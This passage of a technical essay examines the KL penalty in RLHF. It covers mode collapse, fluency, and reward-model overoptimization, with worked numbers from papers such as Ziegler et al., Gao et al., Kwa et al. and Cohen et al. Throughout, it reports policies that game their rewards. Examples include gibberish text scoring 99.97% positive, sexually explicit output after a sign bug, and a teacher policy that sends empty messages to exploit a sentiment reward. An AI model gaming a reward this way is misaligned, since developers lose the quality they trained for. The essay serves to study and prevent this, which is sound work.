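Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using their review classifier's score as the reward. Given a story excerpt ending "He had given her so much and she", the starting model continued "had been unable to give it back". The trained policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The paper prints six of its continuations, two for each of three excerpts, and all six are identical. The policy's average score was about +8.0 in log odds, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of a positive review under the classifier.

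The classifier had not been trained to give low scores to strings no reviewer would write. The policy started as a copy of a fluent model and still ended up producing gibberish. The claims about the reward therefore hold here, but this was an easy test of them. A reward model trained on people's choices might give gibberish a lower score, and the paper shows no unpenalised policy trained with such a reward model. InstructGPT did use one, and its human ratings were poor at a KL coefficient of 0, but the ratings alone do not show whether the text had stopped being fluent. The melody network trained on music rules alone and the odd questions of Batch Q suggest that the problem is not limited to one classifier.

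Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, aiming for an entropy of 30 nats. The average score was again about +8.0 and the text was again gibberish, but it now varied between samples. Thirty nats over 24 tokens is 1.25 nats per token, about the same as an even choice among three or four tokens at every position. A policy can reach that by shuffling a few words that the classifier scores highly. The samples fit this description, since all six contain "Love this ride instantly" surrounded by varying strings of adverbs and sometimes "Liam".

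The entropy bonus lacks the cross-entropy, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives each of the 24 tokens in such a string a probability of one in 10,000, the cross-entropy is 24 × 9.2, or 221 nats. Subtracting 30 nats of entropy leaves a divergence of 191 nats, compared with targets of 6 and 10 nats for the penalised story policies. With β = 0.1, the penalty would subtract 19 points from the reward, more than twice the classifier's score.

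### What the reference model protects

*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tests the penalty at several strengths, with coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500. The reward was a negative mean squared error, and the coefficients were large because the reward was large too. With a larger coefficient, perplexity (which is higher the worse a model predicts text) rose less, as did the KL divergence and the score that the training was meant to improve. Perplexity does not measure how well a model's own text reads, but the result supports the idea that the penalty preserves what the model has learned about language while limiting gains in reward.

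Probability under the reference model doesn't measure whether the content is good. Ziegler and colleagues found this out when a bug in their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. According to the paper, the model then optimised for negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language". Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocuous the excerpt, and the team described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

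The penalty can also preserve mistakes. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) describe the penalty's purpose as maintaining basic capabilities such as language structure. They trained a small GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Most of the written steps needed no change, but the model made errors at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the longer number as if it were shorter. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right token at these points often rose and then fell back to its initial level.

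To fix this, they weighted each token's penalty by how certain the reference model was at that point, measured by how far its entropy fell below the maximum. The penalty then stays strong where the reference model is certain and weakens where it is uncertain. The model trained this way did significantly better. It was a small model on a simple task, but the experiment suggests that the standard penalty is broader than fluency requires, since it applies the same rule to a corrected digit as to a broken sentence.

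### How the best policy can be narrow

Ziegler's team and Stiennon's both described the penalty as an entropy bonus that preserves variety. Whether it does so depends first on what the penalised objective asks for. The tilted distribution gives an exact answer for any two texts, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out. Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for the other removes Z and leaves

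log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

A policy that has collapsed onto one text may have correctly maximized reward minus the KL penalty, because a small β can turn a slight difference in reward into a large difference in probability. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher on the log-odds scale of OpenAI's reward models, people would be expected to prefer it only 52.5% of the time. With the β of 0.05 used for summaries in 2020, the optimal policy produces it e², or about 7, times as often as the other. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the factor is e⁵, about 150. With 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, it is e¹⁰⁰, more than 10⁴³.

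If two texts earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. If one correct solution is a thousand times more likely than another under the reference model, it remains a thousand times more likely under the optimal policy.

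When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which text wins. GX-Chen and colleagues built an example with two good outputs. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula gives these odds:

| β | Probability of the better output, relative to the likelier one |
|---|---|
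| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | about 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 billion |

The policy writes both texts equally often only when β is near 0.132. A different pair would balance at a different value, so no single β balances every pair.

*Designed to Mode Collapse* is a strong phrase for this, since a larger β would preserve much of the reference model's variety. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, also titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, makes the more careful claim that the shape of the best policy depends on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together.

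*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. The tilted distribution gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, so the paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a text that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another will never appear in practice, so the guarantee has little practical value.

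Measuring the divergence in the other direction, as GRPO's loss term in effect does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that in this case all strategies except the best-rewarded one get a total probability of at most β/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between that strategy and any other. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the other strategies share at most 1% of the probability. That is far more than the usual penalty would leave them, but the policy is still narrow.

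These results describe the ideal policy, which a real network may be unable to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case a small β favours narrow policies even when the ideal one is varied. Suppose a network can produce either of two policies. One is varied, gives valid answers 95% of the time and diverges by 1 nat. The other always gives the same valid answer and diverges by 8 nats. Each policy's score is its share of valid answers minus β times its divergence. With β = 0.1 the scores are 0.85 and 0.20, so the varied policy scores higher. With β = 0.001 they are 0.949 and 0.992, so the narrow one does. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, and it gives a reason to expect less variety in practice than the formula for the ideal policy allows.

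### What happens to variety in training

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case where, in theory, the model should not collapse to a single answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

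The formula can explain only part of this. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the starting model's odds. The runs that settled on 2 must have moved against those odds, so something in the training narrowed the output, perhaps because one answer happened to come up more often in early samples. The penalty was too small to do much to stop it. If the reference model split its correct answers evenly, giving up one of them would add 0.69 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of about 0.02 points at a β of 0.03.

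*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term "merely opposes" and can restrain only with careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that frequent outcomes receive less reward.

Using some KL penalty still keeps text more varied than using none. *SuperHF* (2023) describes two training runs on the LLaMA model that differed only in the KL term. Without it, the model reached the highest rewards but wrote very similar completions. With a coefficient of 0.35, rewards levelled off slightly lower, and completions stayed about as varied as the original model's. SuperHF uses repeated supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may be different in RLHF.

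The standard reference for RLHF proper has been *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N sampling on how well models handle inputs unlike their training data and how varied their output is. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning but reduced variety. The comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much more variety would be lost with a weaker penalty.

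*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varied the KL coefficient, β. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.075 increased the average of four diversity measures but lowered the reward model's score. This change affected variety more than sampling at a higher temperature during training did. Adding a reward for novelty increased variety further at the same β, without lowering the score.

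"Variety" can mean several things, and training need not move them together. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and tested it on creative questions:

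| Model | Reward in training | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a related algorithm | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL direction | 15.42 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, other KL direction | 15.33 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

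GRPO and RLOO made answers more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed relative to the standard error of about 0.25. This loss of variety in meaning is much milder than the collapse onto a single digit.

The team's own remedy, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. It then replaces each good answer's reward with the reward of this most likely one, plus β times the log of how many times more likely this one is than the answer being scored. This removes the original differences in reward among good answers and exactly cancels the reference model's preference among them, so the best policy produces them all equally often. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with MARA produced both numbers at nearly equal rates. On the creative questions, MARA scored best on two of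 the three measures of variety, but not on the one for variety of meaning.

Narrowing can also spread beyond the questions that caused it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts how many different final answers a model gives to each problem in a training set. The count was lower after reinforcement learning than for the base model, even on unsolved problems, for which the model had never received a reward. Concentrating on known answers to some problems had apparently made the model less likely to try different answers to others.

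A stronger penalty can delay such effects, but developers have found that it also hurts performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that in GRPO training on mathematics, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 postponed the run's collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. Lambert describes the same trade-off in TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

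### Staying close without a penalty

Setting β to zero did not ruin these models, which suggests that the penalty is not all that keeps a policy fluent. Lambert shows one reinforcement learning run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with no penalty. Over about a million training samples, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

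Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. When the models performed similarly on the new task, those trained with GRPO had kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while the supervised ones had lost a good deal.

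Models forgot more the further they moved from the original model. In an image-classification task small enough to train to completion, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, the figure was 71%. The best predictor was KL(ρ, π), the reverse of the penalty's direction, although the penalty's own direction came close in the image task, at 93%. Supervised training could do even better than reinforcement learning when it used the set of correct labels closest to the original model, which suggests that the model's final distribution matters more than the training algorithm.

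Reinforcement learning tends to end close to the starting model because the policy learns from its own samples. To check this, the team compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained on the policy's own answers and two on a fixed set, and one method in each pair also trained on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers made little difference, but the policies trained on their own answers moved less from the starting model and forgot less than those trained on the fixed set.

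Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.7 and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Discarding the wrong samples leaves B at 67% and C at 33%, a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the starting model. No policy that is always correct can be closer. Training on a supervised dataset containing only C would pull the policy 2.30 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest fully correct policy that the model can represent. The tilted distribution approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero, so in this setting a very small penalty and no penalty have the same ideal result.

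Ziegler's unpenalised policy also started from a fluent model and learned from its own samples, but it ended up writing gibberish, most likely because of its reward. A mathematics problem has many fluent solutions that earn the full reward, and once the policy finds them, it gains nothing by moving further from the starting model. The review classifier's score had no such limit, so odder text could always earn a little more. Among the policies with the highest score, even the one closest to GPT-2 may write gibberish.

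The claim that an unconstrained policy will lose its fluency therefore holds only when losing fluency raises the reward. In that case, the KL term appears to provide much of the protection against the loss. When a checker gives full reward to ordinary text, the starting model and the policy's own sampling may provide most of the protection. InstructGPT fits this reading, since it was trained against a learned reward with no fixed maximum and lost benchmark performance even with a penalty.

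The evidence for such a division is indirect. Shenfeld and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks, not how well the models wrote, and they warn that the pattern is untested at the scale of the largest models. They also did not vary the type of reward, and Ziegler's policy differs from theirs in model, task and algorithm as well as in type of reward. Staying close to the original model does not guarantee variety either, because dropping half of the possible answers adds little divergence.

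## Does the penalty keep the reward model reliable?

Keeping the policy where the reward model can be trusted is the only purpose that appears in all three OpenAI papers. In the simplest version of RLHF, the reward model learns from comparisons of texts written by the reference model. Its scores are probably accurate for similar text and less accurate for other text. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce text with high scores, including text that scores highly only because of errors in the reward model. If these errors grow with distance from the reference model, limiting that distance should limit the harm. Jaques and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2019 about value estimates learned from a fixed set of conversations.

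### A trust region that does not move

In optimisation, a trust region is the area around a known point where an approximation is accurate enough to use. PPO and the KL penalty are both meant to keep a policy inside such a region, but for different approximations. PPO relies on estimates from samples of a recent policy and draws new samples after every update, so its region moves with the policy. The KL penalty guards against errors in the reward model. If nobody retrains the reward model, the region where it is accurate doesn't move, so the reference model should stay fixed too.

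The penalty's direction is better suited to keeping the reward model reliable than to preserving variety. A policy that drops half of the reference model's texts is less varied, but the reward model is as accurate as before on the texts that remain. The reward model is more likely to be wrong on text that the reference model rarely produces, and KL(π, ρ) penalises the policy for producing such text.

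If the argument is right, quality should start to fall once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model, even while the reward model's score keeps rising. It also follows that a policy with a small divergence from the reference model should be safe.

### What happens as the policy moves away

Stiennon and colleagues tested the first prediction by training policies against an earlier version of their reward model with a range of penalty coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

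One of these policies was 250 nats from the supervised model. Over 48 tokens that is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. The final policies were much closer, at 14 and 18 nats. The experiment shows that a strong enough penalty prevented the decline, but not whether stopping training earlier would have done the same.

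In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

Their explanation is that a small change to the starting policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change. The divergence is zero at the starting point and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and grows with the square of the change. The gain in reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence. The tilted distribution follows the same rule if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. With a standard deviation of σ, the average reward rises by σ√(2·KL), which is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8.

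This relation concerns the reward model's score, which may be wrong. To check the score, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and used the second only to evaluate them. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust. Two models trained on the same kind of data may share mistakes, which this check would miss.

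The penalty had little to do with this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. The team said it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Overoptimization did occur earlier in the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples.

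### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Measuring the decline in detail with human judgements would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, and then trained policies against the proxies. They could then calculate any policy's gold score without human labelers.

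For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π, ρ)

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. (They are α and β in the paper, but that β is not the penalty coefficient.) The fits could use the same a for reward models of all sizes, while b fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

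Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the formula simplifies to x(1 − log x) times the maximum gain. The shape is therefore the same for every reward model:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain in gold score, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| equal | 100% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
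| 16 times | −155% |

According to the formula, a policy that stops at a quarter of the best divergence keeps most of the benefit, while one that reaches 7.4 times the best divergence ends up no better than it started. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

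*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the gold score.

### A penalty or an early stop?

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, policies trained with a larger penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, the team set it to zero in all their other experiments. They cautioned that the penalty's effect could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

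If the result holds generally, the size of the distance matters but not how it is limited. The result would also fit InstructGPT's poor human ratings with a coefficient of 0, because an unpenalised policy trained for the usual time may have gone past its peak. A penalty is convenient because training can continue without the policy drifting much further. But someone still has to choose the coefficient, and the reward model's own score does not show where the peak is.

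PPO limits how far each step can move the policy, so even the unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

The gold standard is also a neural network with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. The experiment leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

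### A small average can hide a large change

The second prediction, that a small divergence means safety, is harder to defend. Suppose the reference model writes a certain harmful text once in a million responses. The policy writes it more often and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions. At 1%, the divergence is

0.01 · log (0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log (0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.082 nats

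| How often the policy writes the text | KL(π, ρ) in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.082 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| always | 13.8 |

Making the text 10,000 times as common produces less than an eighth of the divergence that discarding half of the reference model's texts would. The larger final summarisation policy was 14 nats from its reference model, which is enough divergence for a policy to always write a text that the reference model would write one time in a million.

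With the β of 0.05 used for those summaries, the penalty for the increase to 1% lowers the average reward by 0.004 points. The increase still pays off for the policy if the text scores 0.41 points more than its other texts, a difference at which the reward model predicts that the text would be preferred 60% of the time. Because the divergence is averaged over prompts, it changes even less when the harmful text is confined to a few of them. If the policy always writes the text on one prompt in ten thousand and never on the others, the average divergence rises by 0.0014 nats.

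Gao and colleagues made the same point in general terms: a very small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Changes unrelated to the reward can also increase the divergence without making the policy better or worse.

The penalty completely rules out text that the reference model can never produce, but there is no such text, because language models give every possible text some probability.

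### Rewards with heavy tails

Whether a policy gains from making rare texts more common depends on how high their rewards can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* using the theory of heavy-tailed distributions. A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

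Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant. Since those texts score more than t, the average reward rises by about c or more. With c = 1, compare a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t):

| Tail | Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | KL(π, ρ) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
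| heavy | 100 | 10^−6 | 1% | 0.082 |
| heavy | 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.01% | 0.0017 |
| light | 100 | about 10^−43 | 1% | 0.94 |
| light | 10,000 | about 10^−4343 | 0.01% | 1.00 |

The average reward rises by 1 to 1.5 points in every row. With the light tail, this requires a divergence of about one nat, but with the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The same construction works for any c, so with the heavy tail a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence.

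Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a light one, a policy that gets high reward with almost no divergence from the reference model must get it almost entirely from error, because its average quality cannot be much better than the reference model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates the result, since average quality ends up no better than the reference model's but not necessarily worse.

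They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

#### How likely is it in practice?

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow, which may still improve quality. They are more worried about a cap or a target for the divergence, such as the target in Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller. When the divergence can't grow, a policy can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up quality elsewhere to do so.

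A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot have a heavy tail. They could still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach, so the team tested for this with two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for the Llama texts were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, as were the Pythia-based model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify.

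They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to attack language models. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026 points, yet it would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats because the sequence was so improbable under Llama. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out better exploits.

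Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even if reward models have light tails, because error and quality are not independent. They describe a reward that is correct on average at every level of quality but makes large errors only on mediocre texts. Nearly all texts with extremely high scores are then mediocre ones that the reward greatly overrates. Light tails alone therefore do not make a reward safe to optimise. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it could introduce a new error in tasks such as stock trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

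### A reference model that cannot rule things out

The trust-region argument also depends on the reference model being safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference model ρ only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Training the reference model reduces KL(people, ρ), and the penalty limits KL(π, ρ) for the policy π, but KL(π, people) can be infinite even when both are small. For example, if people never take a certain action and the reference model takes it 1% of the time, KL(people, ρ) is 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference model then has zero penalty, but KL(π, people) is infinite.

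Careful imitators make this problem worse in unfamiliar situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how people behave, giving more weight to those that fit the data. Cohen and colleagues studied a version in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs and shorter programs start with more weight. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes identical predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts whatever earns the highest reward. Both programs fit past data equally well, so the longer program's weight relative to the shorter one's depends only on its extra length, halving with each additional bit.

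If the extra length were 20 bits, the second program would have about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy could wait for the event and then follow the second program forever, with a total divergence of at most about 14 nats. More training data barely helps because, although it makes simple unprecedented events less common, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

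The argument depends on the assumptions that near-maximal reward means bad behaviour, that the policy can find the relevant strategy, and that the reference model is close to an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a policy that started from the same model wrote the teacher's. The reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1. They replaced the penalty with a network design that limited total divergence to 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

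At 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and a silent conversation had room for many replies. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because after a few empty messages Mixtral also gave more of them a high probability. At 10 nats, the same strategy worked only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat one in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat one in 89%.

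The team doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations (the share that corresponds to 10 nats) had a teacher who kept answering statements such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they were right, Mixtral gave silence more probability than people would, and the policy exploited the difference. Empty lines were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who looks only at divergence per token could therefore miss the problem.

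The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm that high reward leads to simple behavior. Silence was probably the best strategy, but that is not why it was simple. The reward was also unusually easy to exploit. Still, the pattern resembles the long carbon chains in Jaques and colleagues' molecule experiment, where a repetitive output incurred little KL penalty because the reference model assigned high probability to further repetition.

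Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, rather than the average. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0, 1% and 2%, the average might be 1%, but the pessimistic value is 0. As long as one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a limit on KL(π, ρ) also limits KL(π, people). These lowest probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, and they list both this and the need for human help as limitations.

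### Penalising rare text more heavily

The KL divergence is lenient towards rare texts because it grows only with the logarithm of π/ρ. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · [π(y) / ρ(y) − 1]

| Change to the policy | KL(π, ρ) | χ²(π, ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard half of the reference model's texts | 0.69 | 1 |
| Raise one text from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

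The first change is larger in KL divergence, but the second is a hundred times larger in chi-squared divergence. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, while under a chi-squared penalty the factor grows only linearly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from this divergence. They assume that the reward used in training and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, on text from the reference model. Let g be the policy's gain in the training reward over the reference model, in standard deviations. Its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

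[g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy keeps the higher-reward half of the reference model's texts. If rewards are normally distributed, g is 0.80 and the guaranteed gain is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. For the one-in-a-million text, the term subtracted from g is 6, so the bound guarantees no gain unless that text scores more than about 600 standard deviations above the rest.

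The assumption is easier to check than a claim about all possible text, because it concerns only what the reference model writes. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence also prevents the heavy-tailed exploit, but only if the reward has a finite variance. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 at the first threshold and 10,000 at the second, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks.

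Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one for training. The scores are medians of five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Policy | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

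Without a penalty, the policy became far worse than the model it started from. The KL penalty prevented this, and the chi-squared penalty improved on it little if at all, since the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer would not have. The comparison did not include an unpenalised policy stopped early, so it does not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding.

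When a penalty keeps a trained policy close to a reference policy, what it compares can matter more than which divergence formula it uses. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulation of insulin treatment, with a training reward that emphasised cost. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Training with a KL penalty on the actions gave −73.4 thousand, because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising the divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies encountered gave −48.9 thousand with KL and −47.6 thousand with chi-squared. For a single chatbot response, comparing actions is the same as comparing situations and actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

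They also cite *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). This mainly theoretical paper uses a chi-squared penalty in a method that learns directly from comparisons.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

A developer can also extend the region where the reward model is accurate. Bai and colleagues did this by deploying their best policies, collecting new comparisons of the text those policies wrote, and training a new reward model and then a new policy. To rule out the effect of having more data, they compared two training runs with about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only the original data. In the other, two-thirds of the data came from best-of-N sampling and from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the newer data.

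Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula implies for this approach. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · [a − b log (d/k)] = d · (a − b log d) + b · d · log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining, which grows with the distance covered and, more slowly, with the number of stages. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The paper did not test either assumption.

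New comparisons are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They start from the observation that a reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so the best fit for the reference model's text differs from the best fit for the current policy's text. Even unlimited data from the reference model would not remove the difference. Their method therefore pauses training at intervals and refits the reward model with a weight on each comparison:

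w = [π(y₁) · π(y₂)] / [ρ(y₁) · ρ(y₂)]

If the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to write one of the texts and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. This weighting fits the reward model mainly to the kind of text the policy now writes, without new labels or samples. On Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, the method did significantly better than standard RLHF with PPO and than several other methods, including one that also retrains the reward model.

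The weights work only while the old comparisons include enough text like the policy's. For pairs that the policy would write, the average log weight is twice the KL divergence, so at 5 nats a typical weight is about e^10, or 22,000. A few comparisons can then dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues mention ways to even out the weights, though these add some bias, and their bound on the reward model's error grows with the largest weight. Refitting lets the policy move further than a frozen reward model would allow, but there is still a limit, and they keep the KL penalty in the objective.

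### Rewards checked by a program

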